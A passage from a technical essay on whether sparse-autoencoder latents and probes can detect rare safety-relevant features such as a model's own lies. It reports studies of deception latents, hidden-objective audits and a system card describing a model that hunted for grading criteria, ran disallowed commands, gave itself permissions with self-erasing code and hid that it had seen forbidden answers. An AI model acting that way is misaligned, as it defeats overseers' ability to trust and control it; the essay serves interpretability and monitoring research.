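The researchers then examined lies with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 latents. They searched the automatically written labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Four of the latents they found, labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. But the game is full of hidden roles, and the paper does not compare lies with honest answers in the same game, so the secrecy latent may have been responding to the setting rather than to the lies.

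In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, with more than 100 latents from a dictionary made by Goodfire. They turned each latent all the way down and then all the way up. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. By contrast, adjusting a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

The failure to stop the lies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the deception latents may already have been inactive, and suppressing an inactive latent changes little. Suppressing three latents at once did occasionally prevent a lie, but it made the model's text much less coherent. Turning up a latent for "people falling for deception or trickery" could also make the model lie on prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

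The researchers are more optimistic about unlabeled latents. They used 149 prompts to offer Llama a chance to trade on inside information, and compared cases where it made the trade with cases where it refused. The overall pattern of active latents differed clearly between the two groups. But the latents that differed most represented quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may have detected the trade rather than dishonesty.

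### Latents in audits and system cards

Anthropic has had more success using latents to investigate its own models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models (networks that score responses during training) would rate highly, even when it could identify the ratings as flawed. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. The audit combined SAEs with searches of the training data and questioning of the model, so its success can't be attributed to SAEs alone.

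System cards, in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model, have since begun to include evidence from latents. Anthropic used latents as one of several tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A few months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described using them to monitor a model during training on a much larger scale.

For Mythos, the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behavior and cheating on graded tasks. An automated system wrote pairs of examples with and without each concept and used them to identify the matching latents. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these latents reached a value in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts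 into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while Mythos searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be graded on. In another, latents for snooping and for bypassing security fired while Mythos found a way to run commands that its tools did not allow.

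Anthropic also examined two cases in which early versions of Mythos covered up something they had done. In one, the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the answer without disclosing that it had seen it in the records, and deliberately widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired as it chose the margin. No worrying latents had fired when it wrote the search, which fits the view that it made the search too broad by accident.

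In the other case, Mythos gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions fired as Mythos wrote the line that activated the code. These two cases are the clearest published examples both of features close to deception having their own latents and of latents firing when a model acts, not only when it reads about the act.

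These results do not provide a detection rate. The monitoring starts from latents that fire, so it cannot reveal misconduct during which they did not fire. In the cover-ups, the researchers already knew what the model had done when they looked for relevant latents. Many latents are active on every token, so a few with fitting labels could turn up by chance, although the contrast between the accidental search and the later concealment makes that less likely. The system card does not report the width of the dictionary or the share of the listed concepts that had a latent.

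The steering results for Mythos also make those from the game harder to interpret. In one transcript, the model searched the computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials. Turning down a latent for unsafe and risky code made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning the latent up also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more frequent, but a larger one led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the dangerous act and the idea that it is wrong. A deception latent could therefore affect a model's behaviour even if turning it up did not produce more lies.

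### Why would a deception latent stay silent?

The two sets of results may differ partly because of the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose latents by searching automatic descriptions, while Anthropic chose them by testing which latents distinguished matched examples. Automatic descriptions can be wrong: a latent labeled "deception and betrayal" might actually respond to quarrels in novels, and its failure to activate during a lie would then not be evidence about deception.

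Some evidence suggests that useful latents can lack an obvious label. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to build a public copy of the model from Anthropic's audit. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* used 3,573 pairs of responses in which the model either hid its objective or admitted it. Of the 65,536 latents in a public dictionary, 43 differed between the two kinds of response under a strict statistical test.

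The strongest examples for one of these latents contained stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and those for another began by praising the user's question. Both are ways to avoid answering, so the latents may track evasive wording rather than the intention to conceal. The difference also disappeared when the analysis included the conversation before the response. A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, found that the latents associated with deflection appeared only after adversarial training, in which the model learned to hide its objective under questioning. They did not appear when the model had only been trained to exploit the reward models.

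A correctly labeled latent might also represent deception as a topic and not respond to the act. This may be common, but it does not fully explain the results from the game. The rules mention lying and deception several times, so a latent for the topic should have activated somewhere in the prompt, unless the researchers looked only at the model's answer. The researchers also found that the latents did not activate on some transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader that hid insider trading from its managers. A latent for the topic should have activated there too, because Gemma was only reading about someone else's deception.

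Gemma may not have represented its statement as deception, because a false claim of innocence is a normal move in a game about secret identities, and the prompt had told Gemma to win. Smith and colleagues describe the difficulty of distinguishing lies from role-play, and that difficulty applies here even though the statement was plainly false.

Absorption could also keep a correct latent from activating. If the secrecy latent had absorbed these cases, its direction would contain part of the direction for deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues could have tested this by removing that part and measuring the effect on the lie, as in the spelling experiments, but they did not. One difficulty for this explanation is that four deception latents were inactive together, so other latents would have had to take over the relevant cases from all four.

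The dictionary may have had no latent for the model's own lies. By the one-over-N rule, 16,000 latents are probably far too few for a feature that rare, and the Llama dictionary is only about four times as wide. If a probe could detect the lie in the activations but no small group of latents could, that would support this explanation over the others.

The choice of layer matters too. The paper doesn't state which layer of Gemma the dictionary came from, and information can move between tokens and layers, as it did in the spelling experiments. Layer is a less convincing explanation for Llama, because Goodfire's dictionary covers layer 50 of 80, about as deep in the model as the layer Anthropic used for Mythos.

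Unreliable labels and a narrow dictionary are enough to explain the lack of response in Gemma. Neither can explain why some latents responded to Mythos's own misconduct, and without knowing the width of Mythos's dictionary, we can't tell whether size made the difference. Mythos may also represent its own misconduct more strongly than Gemma does, or it may use the same features for its own misconduct as for other people's, and those features are much more common.

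### Safety latents at different L0s

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a direct test of dictionary size, but it varied only L0, not width. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 20,480 latents each on layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They counted the latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, using pairs of texts that differed only in whether they contained a given concept. The results below are for the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately.

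| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The reconstruction error fell with each increase in L0, but the number of safety latents peaked at an L0 of 200. The dictionary with the lowest error had no safety latents. Its L0 was close to the activation's 2,048 dimensions, where good reconstruction is trivial. The peak is close to the L0 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries classified text best.

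A larger count does not necessarily mean that more features survived, because some of the 1,160 latents may be finer versions of the 366. However, Weng and colleagues also found broader coverage of sexual content at an L0 of 200. The descriptions at that setting predicted the latents' activity less accurately than those at an L0 of 20. The count also depended on which part of the layer the dictionary was trained on. At an L0 of 200, a dictionary trained on the layer's full activation had 505 safety latents, less than half as many as the one trained on the MLP's output.

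The study provides little evidence about rare features, because the researchers trained their SAEs on questions and answers about the same four subjects. Deception by the model also differs from these subjects because it is a behaviour rather than the topic of a text.

No published study appears to have followed a labeled set of rare safety features across a range of widths and L0 values. Predictions about these features therefore rest on results for substitutes such as chemical elements, first letters and simulated features. No one has measured the width at which a latent for a model's own lies first appears, or whether a wider dictionary would have a latent that fires on the same lies.

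## Where does the information go when no latent carries it?

A dictionary can carry information about a feature that has no latent of its own. In the earlier example, the latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state together identify New York City, so the dictionary lacks only a label for the combination.

The model may also have a separate direction for New York City. The two latents cannot reproduce that direction, so it ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Someone who reads only the latents would miss it, but a probe on the activation could still detect it. Similarly, when models lied and the deception latents did not activate, the lies might have shown up in a combination of other latents or only in the error.

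### Reading several latents at once

A dictionary's width barely limits how many situations it can distinguish. With 16,384 latents and 40 active at a time, there are about 2⁴⁰¹ possible sets of active latents. A probe can detect a particular combination by adding the values of the relevant latents and checking whether the total passes a threshold that no single latent reaches.

This works only if the more common features are enough to identify the rare one. Latents for "talking to a user" and "stating a falsehood" are both active when a model lies to its user, but also when it makes an honest mistake or writes wrong quiz answers at the user's request. A lie differs in the intent to mislead. If the model represents that intent in a separate direction that no latent covers, the other latents may not reveal it. In the four-feature example, punctuation, French and medicine occur independently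 of lying, so a dictionary with latents for only those three can't show whether the model is lying.

### Splitting the error in two

A lot of the activation is left in the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues report that the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so the error could contain up to 35 percent.

For *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark took about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

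x − x̂ = Bx + r

Bx is the linear error. The remainder r, which B can't predict, is the nonlinear error.

A feature that the dictionary omits should mostly end up in the linear error. Suppose feature i has strength fᵢ and a unit-length direction wᵢ at right angles to all the others. Omitting it leaves an error of fᵢwᵢ. Multiplying x by the fixed matrix wᵢwᵢᵀ gives exactly this error, because the matrix picks out the part of x along wᵢ. Under superposition the directions overlap, so the match is only approximate.

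B explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation usually explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length.

The two parts behave differently as dictionaries grow. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 close to 60, the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained is roughly

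0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

where n is the width. The nonlinear error stays at about 12.2 percent of the variance at every width. The table works out what this implies.

| Width | Total error | Linear error that shrinks with width | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

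Engels and colleagues interpret the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary widens as features it has not learned yet. Under that interpretation, missing features make up only about 15 percent of the error at a million latents. The rest would remain at any dictionary width, although a higher L0 reduces the nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width.

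The researchers trained a new SAE on each part of the error to check whether the nonlinear part contains fewer features than the linear part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, versus 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. The differences are small, so the nonlinear error may well contain some features too. Choosing the active latents with a slower search instead of the encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear part.

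The model uses both parts of the error, so the nonlinear part is not just noise. When the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

All these figures are averages over ordinary text, so a rare feature hardly affects them. The researchers fitted B on 150,000 activations, which would include one or two cases of a feature present on one token in 100,000.

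Watching for unusually large errors requires no labels, but it would rarely reveal a single missing feature in a real dictionary, where the error contains a fifth to a third of the variance even on ordinary text. It would work perfectly in the four-feature example, because a dictionary with latents for the three common features makes errors only when the model lies.

### Probes on activations and probes on latents

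If a probe can read a property from the activations but comparable probes can't read it from the latents, the dictionary has probably lost the property or made it much harder to read.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this comparison in early 2025 for harmful intent in users' prompts. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for its word count. The researchers tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

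Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on new kinds. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts, so the dictionary had no clean latent for harmful intent. About 20 latents together fitted the familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the new ones.

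The most direct test of lost information was a probe on the reconstruction, which combines the contributions of all the latents. Its AUC was 0.0018 lower than the activation probe's on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. On the new prompts, its AUC of about 0.95 means it ranked about one harmful-harmless pair in 20 wrongly, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the activation probe. The dictionary therefore kept nearly all the information needed to recognize familiar harmful prompts but lost some that helps recognize unfamiliar ones.

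The DeepMind researchers could not tell why no small set of latents did better. Harmful intent may be a judgment that depends on many features and on the prompt labelers' values, rather than a single feature of the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard methods that use raw activations.

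To avoid choosing methods in hindsight, the researchers picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including latent probes among the candidate methods slightly lowered the average score. They then made the tasks harder, since interpretable latents might help most when the data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, or gave up to half of the examples random wrong labels. Latent probes gave no average advantage in any of these settings.

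Dictionary width made little difference to the latent probes, while a higher L0 improved them. This is expected for common properties, which 16,000 latents can already describe in combination. It doesn't show that width is unimportant for rare features, because even the 5 percent class is thousands of times as common as lying in the four-feature example.

Having a dedicated latent did not guarantee reliable detection either. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one for the phrase "living room" that detected it in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A probe on the activations generalized better to French.

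### Can latents reveal lies?

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a similar comparison for lies told by the model itself. They used layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. Averaged over the four kinds, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on latents. Because neither probe did better than guessing, the comparison shows little about what the dictionary lost.

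In a more useful test, the researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of lie. They appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, recorded the activations at the end, then trained each probe on half the examples and tested it on the other half.

| What the model lies about | AUC, raw activations | AUC, latents |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.92 | 0.92 |
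| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes on the latents did about as well as probes on the activations, so the dictionary preserved most of what a simple probe could use to detect these lies. But the probe could use every latent, so the result doesn't show that any single latent represents lying. The follow-up question may also have made the lies easier to detect, because it mentions deception just before the point where the probe reads the activations. A monitor that runs while the model is writing the lie wouldn't have that cue.

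In the DeepMind results too, the reconstruction was almost as good as the activation on familiar examples, and the loss appeared only on new ones. Moustafa and colleagues could not check for such a loss, because their probes on raw activations did not transfer to new kinds of lie.

### Why not just use probes?

Probes on activations seem to avoid the limit on dictionary size entirely. Someone who wants to detect a behavior can collect a few thousand examples, half of them positive, so its rarity in ordinary text no longer matters. A probe for lying also doesn't need a dictionary latent that might otherwise go to medicine or legal language.

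A probe learns only the property its labels describe. Labels for deception are hard to get, and a probe trained on one kind of lie can be badly wrong about another. Moustafa and colleagues tested Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, on false denials of hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on other lies had an AUC of about 0.14, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

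A dictionary doesn't depend on labels in this way, and it may reveal something nobody thought to look for. When the DeepMind researchers examined latents, they found that one of those that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the activation probe's near-perfect score was partly due to the dictionary.

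Latents can also expose wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models relabeled a sample of 1,000 sentences by majority vote, and a quarter of the labels changed. On those sentences, the latent matched the new labels considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

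This advantage is smaller than it seems, because researchers can also find both problems without a dictionary. The sentences on which an ordinary probe disagreed with the labels were mostly ungrammatical too. In another dataset, a latent revealed that text written by AI tended to end in a period. The researchers could have learned the same thing by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most. But training a probe requires a labeled dataset, even if the labels are faulty, and no such dataset exists for a behavior that nobody has imagined.

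The hardest case is a behavior that is both unexpected and rare. Nobody would train a probe for it, and a dictionary would probably have no latent for it.

### Do neurons escape the width budget?

Some researchers now propose studying the model's own neurons instead of learned dictionaries. The MLP in each layer contains thousands of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the activation. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

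Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these units have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

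In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on seemingly unrelated text, about a Gospel and about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

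A layer's neurons together reproduce the output of its MLP exactly, so no feature can be lost to reconstruction error. But a feature can still lack a neuron of its own. When Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. A language model could likewise have one neuron for many kinds of dishonesty. The number of neurons limits how many features can have their own, and the only way to raise that limit is to train a larger model.

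Finer distinctions would then depend on combinations of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. But a person would have to read a lot of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. That leaves 320 active neurons per layer, more than the number of latents usually active in an SAE (its L0). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9 percent. Larger models need more neurons, although these are a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

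However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, so the long descriptions may not be a weakness specific to neurons. The comparison also depends on which part of the model is being described. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not in the neurons. Many SAEs describe that running total, which would be no easier to describe in a few terms even if the neurons did not compress features.

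The 2.9 percent is also an average over tokens, so it has the same weakness as reconstruction error. If a rare behavior depended on weak activations, removing them would hardly change the average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations, so it matters which texts researchers use to judge whether neurons are understandable.

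A feature's frequency also affects how well neurons represent it, because the model's training loss, like an SAE's, is an average over tokens. Neurons may still represent rare features better than an SAE does, because a model usually trains on far more text. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a feature present on one token in 10 million would occur a million times, compared with about 400 times in the text used to train a small SAE. A chat model has also trained on chat conversations, which the training text of many SAEs lacks.

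Some evidence suggests that neurons can help with safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without using labeled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

Researchers have also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, and used the changes to find hidden behaviors. Some of the models had backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Methods that compare weights don't need text in which the behavior occurs, so its rarity in ordinary use matters less. But they need a copy of the model from before it learned the behavior. If a model picked up a tendency to deceive during its original training, there may be no such copy.

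## Can training be changed to keep rare dangerous features?

An SAE of limited width leaves out a rare feature because p·a², its prevalence times its squared strength, is small. Researchers can increase p by training on text where the feature is more common, or change the loss to give errors on the feature more weight. They can also subtract most of the common features from the activation before training, so that fewer of them take up the SAE's limited width.

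### Enriching the training text

By the one-over-N rule, a feature present on one token in 100 million needs about 100 million alive latents for an even chance of getting its own. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains about 100 such tokens. If a search could collect all 100 in a subset of a million tokens, the feature would be present on one token in 10,000 there, and about 10,000 alive latents would be enough. In general,

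new prevalence = old prevalence × share of cases found × (corpus size ÷ subset size)

If the search found only half of the cases, the prevalence would be one in 20,000. If it found them all but the subset made up only a tenth of the training text, the prevalence would be about one in 100,000.

This calculation is optimistic. The SAE still has only 100 examples to learn from, however often they are repeated. The search also makes related features more common. Searching for lies, for example, would also bring in novels, quarrels and court reports, whose features would compete for the same latents.

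Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, turned the idea into a procedure for training Specialized SAEs. They start with a small sample of text on a subject, search a general corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune an existing SAE on the results. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B, an early Google model. For toxic language, they started with 4,072 tokens and retrieved 5.25 million.

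They compared a keyword search with dense retrieval, in which a language model turns each passage into a vector and the search returns those with the most similar vectors. In some runs they also reranked the results by how closely the change each passage would cause in the SAE matched the change from the sample. They then replaced Gemma's activations with reconstructions and measured how well it predicted physics papers. At the same L0, the dictionaries fine-tuned on retrieved text did better than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Dense retrieval beat the keyword search, and reranking improved the results slightly further.

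The keyword search did poorly on physics questions and answers, which have a different format from the papers in the sample. Repeated training on the sample itself improved results on papers but worsened them on questions and answers. A dictionary trained repeatedly on a few staged lies might likewise learn the format of the staged examples.

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries had gained rare concepts by listing the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly in the model's output. They grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group appeared on at least one latent's list. With dense retrieval, the lists covered many more of the rare tokens, which were often physics terms. This measure suits technical vocabulary, but it would be little help in finding features for deception, because an intention to mislead doesn't lead a model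 to use any particular word.

Their main practical test used a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers specialized the SAEs on 8 million tokens, which they retrieved using only five biographies. They then switched off latents that carried gender information and measured the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of men and women in both professions. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-performing of these four groups.

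| Width | Classifier retrained after editing? | General SAEs | Specialized SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | No | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 32,768 | Yes | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | No | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The gain of 12.5 percentage points in the top row is the paper's best-known result, but it shrinks to half a point when the classifier is retrained. The gains at 4,096 latents are larger, but some of the difference may come from extra training rather than from the choice of text. The researchers made the narrow general SAEs by cutting down wide ones without further training, while the specialized ones had extra training after the cut. Gender is also common in ordinary text, so the test is weak evidence about rare features. Marks, who helped develop the editing method, points out that deleting gendered words also works well on this task.

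### Conversations and safety data

Researchers at Anthropic found few latents specific to biological weapons in their 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the latent that best predicted harmful prompts responded to passages about modifying a virus to evade defenses. Another responded to the dispersal of viral particles. The researchers described these results as preliminary.

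Training a dictionary on conversations instead of general text can help it capture a chat model's refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on 400 million tokens of conversations and the other on the same amount of general text. One latent from the conversation dictionary approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the other dictionary combined. The choice of text mattered more than whether the model had been trained for chat. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on conversations did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on general text.

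The conversation dictionary explained 74 percent of the variance in general text, compared with 81 percent for the other dictionary. The two had the same width, and the conversation dictionary contained conversational features in place of some general ones.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a smaller benefit for detecting harmful intent. Fine-tuning Gemma Scope dictionaries on conversations closed only about half of the gap between latents and an ordinary probe. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the AUC lost through reconstruction fell from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference, although variation between training runs could have hidden a small effect. Even direct examples of harmful intent did not produce a good latent, which fits the suggestion that harmful intent is a judgment based on many features.

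Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models instead of chat models. They trained an SAE of 16,384 latents on 100 million tokens of general text, then on safety data in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. They scored each latent by

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activity on preferred and rejected responses and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all latents. GPT-4o gave 32 of the highest-scoring latents its top rating for relevance to safety. The researchers then used these latents to find the response pairs that most strongly favored safe behavior, and reversed their labels. Reward models trained on the altered data did much worse on safety but about as well on general chat. The latents evidently track what the safety data reward, though the dictionary may have had some of them before the second stage of training.

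### Adding latents without losing old ones

Fine-tuning an SAE can overwrite latents that people have already labeled. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a second one on its reconstruction error, x − x̂, for text from a specialized domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second dictionary has only 1,024 latents, about five of which are active on each token.

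| Dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 69% |
| With a second dictionary | 72% | 77% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 52% | 85% |

The fully fine-tuned dictionary described the debates best but became much worse at describing general text. In the four-feature example, only lying is left in the error, so one additional latent would learn the lying feature, however rare it was. A real dictionary's error contains much else, so a rare feature would still have to compete for the added latents. Koriagin and colleagues also used a billion tokens for each domain, far more than anyone is likely to have of a model's own misconduct.

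### Tilting the loss towards the worst errors

Researchers can also keep the text as it is and stop minimizing the average error. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the loss

(1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i and t is the tilt. When t is close to zero, this is the average loss. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. During training, each example has a weight proportional to e^(tLᵢ), so badly reconstructed tokens have the most influence.

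The table applies the formula to the four-feature example. The dictionary has three latents, and each column gives the loss if it omits a different feature.

| Tilt t | Omit punctuation | Omit medicine | Omit lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 23.8 |
| Infinite (worst case) | 1 | 4 | 25 |

The dictionary should still omit lying at a tilt of 0.1, medicine at 0.5, and punctuation at 10. At an infinite tilt, prevalence has no effect, and the dictionary keeps the strongest features.

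Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs with tilts of 500 and a billion, which in practice minimize the worst error. In a dictionary of 64 latents for a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. The latents also pointed in more varied directions. On physics text, a language model using written descriptions of the latents could predict the activity of tilted latents more accurately than that of untilted ones, so people would probably find the tilted latents easier to understand.

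The researchers also report that rare tokens account for a larger share of coverage in tilted dictionaries. But they scaled each dictionary's total coverage to one, so the share could have risen partly because the dictionary covered fewer common tokens. Tilting also tended to produce broader latents, which catch more cases of a concept but give less precise control over the model.

The method has practical drawbacks. Training with Li and colleagues' methods took up to two or three times as long as training with the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues warn of numerical instability and slow convergence at high tilts. Their tilted SAEs affected the model's predictions about as little as untilted ones in the middle of the L0 range, but outside that middle range they had higher errors or many inactive latents.

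Tilting also gives more weight to noise. Li and colleagues point out that a positive tilt magnifies outliers and a negative one suppresses them. Suppose one token in 100,000 is garbled and leaves an error of 30 with any dictionary. At a tilt of 10, the loss is then about 28.8 whichever feature the dictionary omits, so keeping the feature for lying barely lowers it. At a tilt of 0.5, omitting that feature would still give the highest loss. If the garbling followed a pattern that a latent could reconstruct, a high tilt would favor that latent over the one for lying.

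The effect of tilting also depends on how many tokens the SAE processes at once. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that with one example at a time, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary loss. Muhamed and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens for physics. A feature present on one token in 100,000 would occur in about one batch in 25. If it always caused the worst error in its batch, an extreme tilt could raise its share of the training signal from 0.001 percent to about 4 percent, but would emphasize something else in the other 24 batches.

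Muhamed and colleagues argue that tilting can even shorten the description of the latents' activity. They assume that tilting makes latents slightly more active on a common group of activations and much less active on a rare one. The description gets shorter if this saves more bits on the rare group than it adds on the common one. But the possible saving is small, because reporting whether a latent is active takes at most one bit per token on average. If the rare group is one token in 100,000, the increase on the common group has to stay below about 0.00001 bits per latent per token. The argument may hold when the rare group is a sizable minority of tokens, but it is implausible for a feature as rare as lying.

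Some rare features may be missing only because the dictionary was poorly trained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) measures how well different training methods recover known features. Changes such as redirecting inactive latents towards poorly reconstructed activations and lowering the learning rate near the end of training recovered more features, including rare ones. The paper's own method, BeFOND, recovered even more. Better training doesn't require examples of the dangerous features, but the dictionary still can't hold more features than it has latents.

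### Weighting errors by their effect on the output

Another way to change the loss is to run the rest of the model on the reconstruction and penalize changes in its predictions. Braun and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as end-to-end dictionary learning.

For small errors, if features affect the predictions independently, omitting feature i increases the loss by roughly

pᵢ · aᵢ² · sᵢ

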